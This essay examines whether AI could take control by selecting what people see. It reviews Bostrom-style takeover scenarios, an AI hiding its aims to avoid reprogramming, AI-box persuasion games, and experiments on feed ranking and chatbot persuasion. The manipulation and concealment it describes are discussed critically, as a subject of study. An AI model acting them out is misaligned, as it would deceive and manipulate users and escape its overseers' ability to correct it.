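# Could an AI Gain Control by Choosing What People See?

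## The concern and the argument behind it

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI think that a system could gain power over people without robots or weapons, by choosing what they read, watch and hear. The idea took shape as a reply to the common-sense objection that an AI is a program on a computer and has no hands, so it can't pick a lock, fire a gun or stop anyone from unplugging it. The reply is that it needs only an audience, because the people in that audience can physically act for it. People buy, vote, quit jobs and enlist partly because of what they see on screens, so whoever chooses what they see has some influence over what they do.

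It is hard to judge how much say an AI would gain by choosing what people see. An advert that changes what one shopper in a thousand buys has influence. Taking over a country would require control, meaning the ability to bring about a chosen outcome reliably and to adjust when something gets in the way. Much of the disagreement is about whether ordinary influence can ever grow into control.

### What the systems do

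The systems at issue are information-only: they put out text, images, sound or rankings and have no machinery of their own for moving things. The most familiar is the recommender system, the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees and in what order. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, a survey of AI-driven persuasion, note that companies often tune this software to a particular measure, such as the time people spend on the service. In a typical social feed the software gathers a pool of candidate posts, estimates from the user's past behaviour how likely he or she is to react to each post in various ways, and adds the estimates up:

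$$\text{score} = \sum_a w_a \, P(a)$$

Here *a* is an action such as a like or a reply, *P(a)* is the estimated probability that the user will take it, and *w* is the weight the company gives that action. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10 (invented numbers). A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.12. A post with a 5% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.15 and ranks higher, though the user is only half as likely to like it. The more quarrelsome post ranks first because of the weights the company chose, though nobody there picked that post.

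Another way to build a feed is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that bring more reward, a number the designers define. The feed shows a video, records whether the user stayed, and adjusts. Over millions of rounds, it develops behaviors that no engineer specified. If the designers count reward over weeks instead of over the next click, an action can increase the reward by changing the user, and much of the concern comes from this possibility.

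A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude works differently. Engineers first train it on an enormous body of writing to predict the next piece of a text. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly by using people's ratings of its replies as the reward. The assistant may never rank a post, but it does select which information to include in its replies. If someone asks which of two heart drugs is safer, the reply contains perhaps four facts out of hundreds, and the person never sees the rest.

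Researchers call an AI misaligned when it pursues aims that its makers and users did not want it to have. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks any fixed reward will eventually lead to this, because nobody can list and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat. Time spent on a service is one such reward. The company uses it as a sign that people enjoy the service, but a user who wants to stop scrolling but can't counts as much as one who enjoys it.

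### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early statement is *Cognitive Superpowers*, a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, lists six skills that would matter most to a machine trying to take over the world. One is "social manipulation", which means modelling people's psychology and persuading them. A machine could use it to recruit human helpers, talk a gatekeeper into letting an AI off an isolated computer, or persuade states and organisations to take some course of action. How much the skill helps depends on how far the machine outdoes the people it is trying to influence. With enough of a lead, it could get human collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands", and it would need only an ordinary screen to start.

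In this chapter, Bostrom mentions "biasing information flows" only in passing, next to hijacking politics and manipulating financial markets, so the chapter isn't quite the origin of the fear about feeds. He remarks that such routes may be needlessly slow for a machine that could build its own equipment. In his scenario, the AI needs people only until it has factories, and one pliable accomplice is probably enough to get it there. He also lists the growing use of automated information-filtering among the trends that might help an AI, but doubts that any of them makes a difference. Evidence that an AI could thoroughly persuade one person is not much evidence that it could slightly shift a whole population's views.

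In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the assumption that greater intelligence brings much greater power. Bostrom starts from the observation that slightly better brains gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that a much larger growth in brains earlier in evolution, before humans, had no such effect. A superintelligence might compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, with a much larger brain but without the power a person has over a mouse. Applied to persuasion, this would mean that listeners may limit what even a very clever speaker can achieve, because some aren't paying attention and others made up their minds years ago.

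Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, had already run a sort of experiment on Bostrom's gatekeeper scenario. Starting in 2002, he played an AI locked in a box and typed messages to volunteers who were sure they could keep it there. By his own account, he won the first two games and one of three later games for higher stakes. So a determined person can sometimes talk people out of a firm resolution in a few hours, even when they know the attempt is coming. It's hard to conclude much more, because there were only five players, all self-selected, and a human played the AI. The players also agreed to keep the transcripts secret, so nobody else can check what he said or guess whether it would work on a less willing opponent.

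Many people first met the argument in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. It states the no-hands objection that the AI is "just one program, sitting in a supercomputer somewhere". Alexander concedes that a human dropped among lions with nothing to build from would be eaten, however much cleverer he was than a lion. But he argues that an AI would start inside a working civilisation and could act through it. He offers Hitler as a lower bound on what a superhuman persuader might achieve. That example is weaker than it sounds, because Hitler is one orator, picked out afterwards because he succeeded, and he had a party, a militia and eventually a state behind him.

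Alexander has a better reply to the obvious fix of isolating the AI. Suppose researchers seal it in a cave with no internet connection and let only trained experts talk to it. It might then be safe, but it would be useless. If somebody asks it for a cancer drug, a factory makes the drug, and doctors inject it into millions of people, the AI has a way to affect the world. The same is true of any useful output, because an output is only useful if people act on it.

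Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) moved the argument from an imagined superintelligence to software that billions of people use. Russell stressed that the algorithms behind social feeds aren't particularly intelligent, but claimed that by maximising clicks they learn to make their users more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that this could happen in principle but doubted that it was happening yet. Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) asked what happens when people have better and better tools for persuading each other, such as feeds that decide which news reaches whom and software that tests and targets propaganda. He quoted a forecast by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, of a program that takes any conclusion and any audience and returns the most convincing case. Kokotajlo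 labelled all this speculation. He expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, so that societies would get somewhat worse at working out what is true but would not go mad.

Another essay, *Risks from AI persuasion*, adds that people may come to spend a lot of time with AI companions and assistants, which would create new ways to manipulate them. The worst outcomes it describes are a stable authoritarian order, or a world of closed ideological groups that can barely cooperate.

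In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the original objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, on a page titled *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, they answer that an AI in contact with people can pay them, blackmail them, trick them or simply ask. They give the example of GPT-4o, a model with a habit of flattering its users. When OpenAI withdrew it, many of them demanded it back, which surprised researchers at the company. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what a clever model could do on purpose if this one gathered such loyalty without trying. The users' attachment was real, but complaining to a company takes little effort, and they were asking for something they already wanted. It is harder to get people to do things that demand effort or sacrifice and that they didn't already want to do.

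### Four versions of the worry

By this point, "AI could take over by controlling what people see" referred to at least four different scenarios, which are often confused with one another.

In the story closest to Bostrom's, a misaligned system hides its aims. Alexander's deliberately silly example is an AI whose only aim is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can. It could calculate more digits if it had more computers and wasn't switched off. If it tries to seize computers while it is weak, its makers will probably catch it and reprogram it. If it calculates quietly and seems friendly, they may make it more powerful. A system with nearly any goal would have the same reason to wait, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone building a malicious machine. An information-only system would prepare to take control through what it shows and tells people. If it succeeded, the soldiers, engineers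 and accountants would all still be human, and from outside it might look like one group of people gaining power over the others.

The account closest to Russell's does not require the AI to have any interest in power. An optimiser works to raise a score, which happens to go up when people change in a certain way. Training then strengthens whatever outputs cause that change. This is steering, in the sense of choosing outputs because of the change they will cause in people, and it can happen whether or not the system represents that change as a goal. The result would be a preference shift, a change in what people want that the system caused. Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion for a related reason. They cite Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether the company's chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced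 that it was sentient and said so publicly, though Google had not wanted LaMDA to have that effect.

A human owner can also use the system on others. The AI may do exactly what its owner asks, in which case the problem is the owner's aims. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to move towards whoever has the money, the data and the AI expertise. They point out that a political campaign today still needs volunteers to knock on doors, and that automated, personal persuasion could replace nearly all of them. Volunteers can refuse to help, so a candidate who needs ten thousand of them has to convince them before reaching any voters. A good enough chatbot would remove that check.

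The remaining scenario requires no malicious actor and possibly no steering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well in part because they could not run without them: firms needed workers and customers, rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and stories needed people to make them and pass them on. As AI takes over these roles one at a time, for sensible local reasons, the pressure to serve people weakens. In culture, machines would write the news and the jokes and keep people company, until the ideas that spread are the ones that suit machine production and ranking. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues' description of the end state, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It also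 points out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, which fits this scenario well.

### The argument in five premises

Stated as strongly as its defenders would like, the argument runs as follows.

1. Selecting content changes people. What they believe, want and do depends in part on what a system showed them and what it left out.
2. A system would come to use this, because its training rewards it or because it helps with some aim that the system has.
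3. Someone, or the system itself, can direct small effects of this kind to a chosen end, so that they add up instead of cancelling out.
4. The steering could stay hidden for long enough that people don't stop it.
5. People would supply the physical action.

The four stories lean on these premises very unevenly.

| Version | 1. Selection changes people | 2. The system comes to use it | 3. Small effects reach a chosen end | 4. It stays hidden | 5. People act |
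|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned system with hidden aims | needed | needed | needed | needed, until people can no longer reverse it | needed |
| Optimiser raising its score | needed | needed | not needed | helps | not needed |
| Owner using the system on others | needed | not needed, since the owner decides | needed | needed only if opponents could stop the owner | needed, though the owner has staff |
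| Gradual handover | needed in a weak form | not needed | not needed | not needed | needed until machines take over the work |

The hidden-aims story is the only one that needs every premise, and the only one that ends with a machine deliberately taking control. The optimiser story assumes the least that is specific to AI, and researchers can test it on existing software. In that story, people's wants drift towards whatever is easy to satisfy or predict, which could be very bad but isn't a takeover. A finding that some feed shifts its users' preferences supports premises 1 and 2 but doesn't show whether anybody could direct the shift, so it would be a mistake to carry the alarm straight over from the optimiser story to the hidden-aims story.

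Chin and colleagues are most useful on aiming. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they describe achieving goals as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A feed already runs this loop when it records what users do, computes a ranking, shows the result and records again. But they also require what engineers call requisite variety, which is a range of responses wide enough to deal with whatever disturbs the plan. For someone trying to steer a population, the disturbances include rival feeds, families, wars, prices and boredom. It is far from obvious that rearranging posts is enough to counter all of these.

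How easily a system could persuade people also depends on its goal. Many people already care about money, status or national pride, so a system that pushes them towards these has less persuading to do. One that pushed everybody to devote their lives to digits of pi would have to compete with every more attractive idea. A defender of the argument can answer that the system wouldn't have to persuade people to accept the goal, only a series of steps that each look reasonable, such as building more data centres or trusting the assistant with more decisions. That answer strengthens the argument but makes secrecy more important, because the steps stop looking reasonable once people see where they lead.

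Secrecy is probably more important to the argument than its place in the list suggests. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader imagined a trading program that gathers a large part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets for good and go back to signing paperwork in person before it tolerated that. The same objection applies to feeds. People who noticed that a feed was making them serve someone else's ends could close the app, and a government could ban it. The argument alone can't settle whether they would notice in time, or whether they would still want to leave.

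### How much AI already selects

The concern matters only if AI chooses a large share of what people see, and by late 2026 it does. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in April 2024 that Meta's AI recommended about 30% of the posts in the Facebook feed and more than half of what people saw on Instagram. Those figures understate software's influence, because it also ranks posts from friends, and hardly anyone scrolls far enough to see the four hundredth post.

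Search has moved the same way. It used to return a list of links, and people chose which to open. Google now places a written answer above the links for many queries, and in July 2025 it reported that these "AI Overviews" had more than two billion monthly users. Assistants skip the list. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and a year later AI assistants have more than a billion. People using a feed can scroll past the top item to the next one, but an assistant usually gives one answer, and users have to think to ask for alternatives.

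The two technologies are also starting to merge. In the autumn of 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, the language model of his company xAI, would read every post on the social network X, more than 100 million a day, and match them to users. The code that X published in January 2026 does less than that. It ranks posts with a neural network that engineers adapted from Grok, and they removed the hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant. But the network learns from the record of what each user liked, answered and shared, and cannot read the posts themselves. It scores them with a weighted sum of predicted reactions like the one above. This difference matters a lot for premise 3, because a ranker that works from behaviour can find posts that a user will react to, while one that understood the text could pick posts for the conclusion they argue for.

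## How far the choice of what people see changes them

Premise 1 is best tested on software that only selects from what others have written, because software that also composes its own arguments has more ways to change people. Software that only selects can reorder items, add items from accounts the user never chose to follow, demote an item so far that few people will scroll to it, or omit it. Suppose a man follows 200 accounts, including his town's newspaper. If his feed ranks the newspaper's report on a new tax fourth, he'll probably read it. If it ranks the report 300th, he could still find it, but he almost certainly won't. Heavy demotion therefore has nearly the same effect as omission, yet the company can truthfully say that it removed nothing.

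Experiments on people have found effects ranging from none to very large shifts in how they say they would vote. The size of the effect depends mostly on what the researchers changed and what else the participants could read.

### Early experiments on Facebook and in search

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put a message at the top of the feed for about 60 million adult users. It urged them to vote and showed the faces of up to six friends who had clicked a button marked "I Voted". *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) compared these users with about 600,000 who got the message without the faces and about 600,000 who got no message.

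Facebook assigned people to the groups at random. This matters because people who see a lot of political messages usually care more about politics already, so they would vote more often even if the messages did nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before anyone sees a message, so if they later differ by more than luck can explain, the message must have caused the difference.

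Bond and colleagues looked up about six million of the users in public voting records. Those who saw their friends' faces were 0.39 percentage points more likely to have voted than those who saw no message, which is about four extra voters per thousand people. To compare an effect like this with effects on things like opinions or moods, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (s.d.), a measure of how far a typical person is from the average. For a yes-or-no question on which people split about evenly, the s.d. is close to 50 points, so the message's effect was roughly 0.008 s.d., far below the 0.2 s.d. that social scientists usually call small.

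The message without faces had no detectable effect on turnout. Bond and colleagues estimated that the version with faces produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it. The second estimate is less certain because it depends on tracing influence from friend to friend. Even the direct effect only just passed the usual statistical test, with a P value of 0.02. A message with no effect would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fifty. The experiment also doesn't match premise 1 well, because Facebook added its own request for a particular act to the feed rather than choosing among other people's posts.

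*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, 2014) describes a later experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. For some users, it withheld a share of the friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others a share of those that contained negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own, a drop of about one word in a thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to detect without a very large sample.

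Most of the outcry was about consent, because Facebook hadn't asked users for it, and the journal later published an expression of concern. Critics of the science complained that counting words is a poor way to measure feelings, because someone whose friends seem to have less good news may write in a more muted tone without being sadder.

Experiments on search results produced far bigger numbers. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015) describes experiments in which Americans used a mock search engine to read about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group saw pages favouring Gillard first, another saw pages favouring Abbott first, and a third saw a mixture. After a search of at most 15 minutes, the number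 of people who said they would vote for the favoured candidate had risen by between 37% and 63%, depending on the experiment. These are relative rises, so a 37% rise would take a candidate's support from 40 people in a hundred to about 55.

Only the order differed, so the experiment isolated the effect of ordering. But Epstein and Robertson had picked an election that their participants knew almost nothing about, and the mock engine was their only source during the test. They also asked for a verdict immediately after the search. When they repeated the test on 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 election there, the rise was only about 10%. Those voters were living through a real campaign and were also getting information from posters, relatives and television.

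Ranking seems to most influence people who have no opinion yet and nowhere else to look. This situation isn't rare, since someone comparing two heart drugs is in much the same position as an American comparing the Australian politicians Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. But the effect on them is a poor guide to how a feed affects people who have argued about politics for years.

### Switching the algorithm off

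The best-known test of an ordinary ranked feed took place during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some of the consenting Facebook and Instagram users in their sample a chronological feed, which puts the newest post first, instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources on both, and on Facebook they saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends.

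In a three-month study, Guess and colleagues found that none of this had a statistically significant effect on issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy), affective polarisation (how much more coldly people feel about the other party than about their own) or political knowledge.

Two more experiments from the same project had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. The users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed, including ratings of the candidates and belief in false claims. *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023) tested omission by removing every reshared post from people's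 feeds for three months. Their opinions didn't change either, but they ended up knowing less about the news.

These studies were large, so noise is less likely to have hidden a real effect. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, called the statistical power of the chronological-feed study impressive, but questioned whether a result from the autumn of 2020, during a pandemic and an extraordinary election, would hold in other years.

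People also doubted the results because Meta, which owns both platforms, was a partner in the research. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, an announcement by New York University's research centre CSMaP, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and it could not censor findings. The academics made the final decisions about what went into the papers. Still, they depended on Meta to run the feeds, which turned out to matter.

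Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm to limit misinformation. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to Science, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these changes took place during the experiment. They estimated that the share of untrustworthy news in people's feeds had dropped by about a quarter. The comparison group was therefore using an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual, and Meta dropped that version some months later. The random assignment is still valid, and the two groups did end up with similar attitudes. But the finding applies only to the algorithm Facebook ran during the emergency, which affected attitudes no more than a chronological feed did.

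The emergency is probably only part of the explanation. A chronological feed changes thousands of posts at once, and some of those changes may offset each other. Less abuse might soften people's views while more untrustworthy political material hardens them. Nearly everyone in the study had also used the ranked feed for years. If the algorithm had already changed them, three months without it might not change them back.

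### Switching it on

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited 4,965 active US users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for seven weeks. X had no part in the study. About 1,200 participants had previously used the chronological feed and the other 3,759 the ranked one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

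Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right politically. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime. About 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of the chronological group, and 41% held a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, compared with 33%.

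With so many questions, a few will show a gap by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all those on policy and current news into a single index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true shift could plausibly be a third of the estimate or nearly twice as large. Party allegiance and affective polarisation didn't change.

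Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect. The index moved 0.02 s.d. in the conservative direction, too little to distinguish from zero. A small sample can't explain this, since three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment as in the other half.

To see what the algorithm was doing, the researchers had several hundred participants install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed, and a language model sorted the posts by type and political leaning. The ranked feed was slightly more conservative than the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17% of it instead of 15%, while the liberal share rose by one point. The drop in posts from news organisations was much larger, from 27% of the feed to 11%, and posts from entertainers and political activists replaced many of them. The average post in the ranked feed had about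 13,000 likes, nearly five times as many as in the chronological feed.

Some users then began to follow the people the algorithm had shown them. By the end, 11.7% of those who had switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who hadn't, and the rise was clearest in follows of conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues also worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain. For those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, it held 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

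This would explain the asymmetry. A chronological feed shows whomever the user follows, so a user who goes back to it still sees the activists they followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithm introduces people to accounts, and its effect lasts because they chose to follow them, a choice they probably think of as their own. This may also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where people had years to follow such accounts before anyone switched the algorithm off. It also fits a 2018 experiment in which people quit Facebook for a few weeks and became less polarised, because quitting also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

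The asymmetry might instead come from differences between the two groups of users. X used the ranked feed by default, so people on the chronological feed had chosen it. These users were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news, and they may react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They concede that they could not rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish to be in control.

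Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), a press release, states that the effects continue after people return to a chronological feed, but this is also partly an inference. Nobody in the experiment switched to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks and then back again. The evidence comes from people who were already on the algorithmic feed before the study began, and whose views did not change when they left it.

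Independent researchers mostly praised the study but described limits to what it could show. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert reactions, Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra noted that seven weeks was too short to show the effects of years of use. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid added that all the participants already used X often, so the result may not apply to new users, and that X keeps changing the algorithm. The philosopher Belén Laspra saw shifts on specific issues within people's existing views, but no sign that anyone had switched parties.

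The pattern across parties supports her reading. Democrats, 46% of the sample, hardly changed their views, and most of the change came from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues warn that they had too few people to test this properly. If the pattern holds, the feed mainly strengthened opinions that people were already inclined to have. In University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), Hodler and his co-authors suggest that opinions on current issues change more easily than party identity, which might take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

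Surveys of individuals could also miss changes in how people group together, because people can keep the same opinions while hearing from a narrower set of others. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled what a chronological feed would do to a political debate as a whole, and found that it consistently made the debate less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues had found no effect on individuals' polarisation. The modelling result deserves less weight because it comes from a counterfactual analysis, not an experiment.

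### Moving one kind of post

A ranked feed and a chronological one differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the ranking of posts that expressed partisan animosity. They wrote a browser extension that intercepted the X feed as it loaded, passed it to a language model and rearranged it before the user saw it. Like Gauthier's team, they didn't need X's permission. Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the Facebook emotion study, was also on this team, but this time the participants had agreed to take part.

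*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the procedure. The language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. It flagged any post that expressed at least four. Before the experiment, flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

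The 1,256 participants were US users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and the study ran during the presidential campaign in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, the extension only monitored their feeds. For the next seven, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and, for others, inserted extra flagged posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each of these two groups had its own control group, whose posts stayed in X's order.

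Before and after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts became about two degrees warmer, while people who saw more became about two degrees colder. They detected no difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants also said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

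The 2024 version gives wide confidence intervals. The interval for demotion ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be four degrees or almost nothing. The two halves of the study are more reassuring, because they gave nearly mirror-image results with different people and opposite treatments. Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in mood, with anger moving about five points on a 100-point scale. By the survey at the end of the study, the differences in mood had gone, but the difference in feelings towards the other party remained.

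For the typical participant, the extension pushed down 22 hostile posts a day in one half of the study and inserted about five in the other. Inserting five apparently had about as large an effect as pushing down 22, though the estimates are too rough to be sure. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* that "We didn't remove anything", because she wanted to avoid any suggestion of censorship. That is strictly true, since anyone who scrolled far enough would have reached the demoted posts, but the demotion group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* wrongly reported that the extension removed the posts, though most users would have found it hard to see the difference.

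Jia and her colleagues compare the two-degree shift to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The comparison makes the shift sound larger than it is. Those feelings have cooled by less than one degree a year, so three years of cooling is still only two degrees on a hundred-degree scale. The cooling has also continued for decades, while the shift happened over a week and might fade by the following month. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary for the publisher of Science, notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

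Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* includes other reservations. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo pointed out that the study included only people who read X in a web browser and were willing to let researchers rearrange their feeds. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome thought the intensity of the campaign and the heavily political feeds had probably magnified the effect. He also suggested that the conflicting studies could be reconciled if changing how much people see from each side often does little, while changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect.

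X's own ranking seems to increase political hostility, at least in the short run. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm with those a chronological feed would have shown. The posts the algorithm chose expressed 0.24 s.d. more animosity towards the other political side and made readers feel 0.17 s.d. worse about that side. But Gauthier and colleagues found no change in affective polarisation when people switched the algorithm on, which is a little puzzling. Perhaps the reaction to a nasty post wears off quickly, or the extra entertainment in the ranked feed weakens it.

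### What effects of this size amount to

Few people would notice a friend changing by this much. A shift of 0.12 s.d. would make a person at the middle of the population more conservative than about 55% of people instead of 50%. Two degrees on the thermometer is probably about as large, roughly 0.1 s.d., because Americans' ratings of the other party typically have a standard deviation of something like 20 degrees in surveys.

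But an average can hide a lot of variation. A five-point rise in the share of people who object to the Trump investigations could mean that about one person in twenty changed sides and everyone else stayed put. It could also mean that many people moved a little and only those who were already close to switching changed sides. Someone trying to steer people would prefer the first pattern if they needed a few committed followers, but might be content with the second if they needed a majority. Whether shifts like these could decide an election depends on how close it is and on what the other side is doing.

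Premise 1 is true in the modest sense that selection alone can change people's opinions on current issues, their feelings about opponents and the accounts they follow. There is much less evidence that it changes what people want. The closest finding is a change in people's policy priorities, and no experiment here tested whether a feed can give someone a new ambition or make them care about something they used to ignore. Party identity didn't change in any of the studies that measured it. None of these feed experiments lasted longer than about three months, so we can't tell from them whether small effects build up over years or level off after the first few weeks.

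When researchers substantially changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for months, the users' opinions stayed the same, so changing what people see doesn't reliably change what they think. Whether it does seems to depend on the platform, which posts are moved, and whether the person has already settled into a set of accounts. In Beckwith's summary, the social scientists Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker also warn against generalising: "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

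The asymmetry on X is the most worrying finding for anyone who hopes to fix a bad feed by turning it off. If the effect persists through the accounts people chose to follow, a law requiring every platform to offer a chronological feed would do little for those who had already used the ranked one. They would also have to unfollow those accounts, which they may not want to do.

None of the platforms' algorithms was designed to change anyone's opinions. X's algorithm ranks posts mainly by predicted reactions, so it wasn't rewarded for making anyone think less of Zelensky. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection, Quattrociocchi says the shift in attitudes may be a by-product of the competition for attention. If so, the conservative tilt reflects which posts were getting reactions on X in 2023, and the same software might have pushed people to the left in another country or year.

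*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 social media users in 2024, and four of them were designed specifically to reduce polarisation. But a ranking designed with an aim is different from one that learns how to achieve it. Piccardi's extension applied the same rule to everyone for a week, and it never used people's thermometer ratings to find out which posts had warmed or cooled their feelings. A system that tracked each user's opinions, and kept trying different posts until they changed, might have a much larger effect than 0.12 s.d. Its users would still be influenced by everything else they read and heard, as the participants in Epstein and Robertson's study of search rankings in India were.

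## What AI that answers and converses adds

An assistant can do more than a feed because it writes each reply for the person asking. Suppose a woman asks whether to fix her mortgage rate for two years or five. The assistant gives her one recommendation, worded to fit the savings and new baby she mentioned last month. If she objects that rates might fall, it answers the objection, which neither a feed nor a newspaper column can do.

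Burtell and Woodside listed further advantages in 2023, when there was little evidence for or against them. A model never gets tired. It can draft many replies and send only the one most likely to work. It can also draw on more past conversations than any human adviser has had. Researchers have since tested several of these advantages on tens of thousands of people and found that some matter much less than expected.

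### Search results and sales talk

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers each picked a book to receive from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chat with one of five language models. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored all promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

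Putting the sponsored books near the top of the search results had almost no effect, with 22.4% of people choosing one. Showing them first in the chat, with neutral descriptions, raised this only to 26.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, 61.2% did. A "Sponsored" label and a warning in advance made no statistically significant difference. Telling the model to hide what it was doing reduced the share to 40.7%, still about twice the rate expected by chance.

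So the wording had a large effect, and the order had very little. Order alone moved many votes in the search experiments on the Australian election, but those participants knew nothing about the candidates. Regular readers know what they like and will scroll past a book that doesn't appeal to them.

The stakes were very low, though. After choosing a book, participants could swap it for a dollar, and about two thirds did. People the model had persuaded kept their books as often as everyone else, so they don't seem to have ended up with books they liked less.

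### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each model argued for a position the researchers had assigned. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

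The average model and prompt moved people 9.4 points. Answers on scales like this usually have a standard deviation of about 25 to 30 points, so the shift is roughly a third of a standard deviation, nearly three times what seven weeks of X's algorithm produced. This comparison overstates the chatbots' relative effect a little, because they argued about a single issue and the researchers measured the result immediately.

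Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

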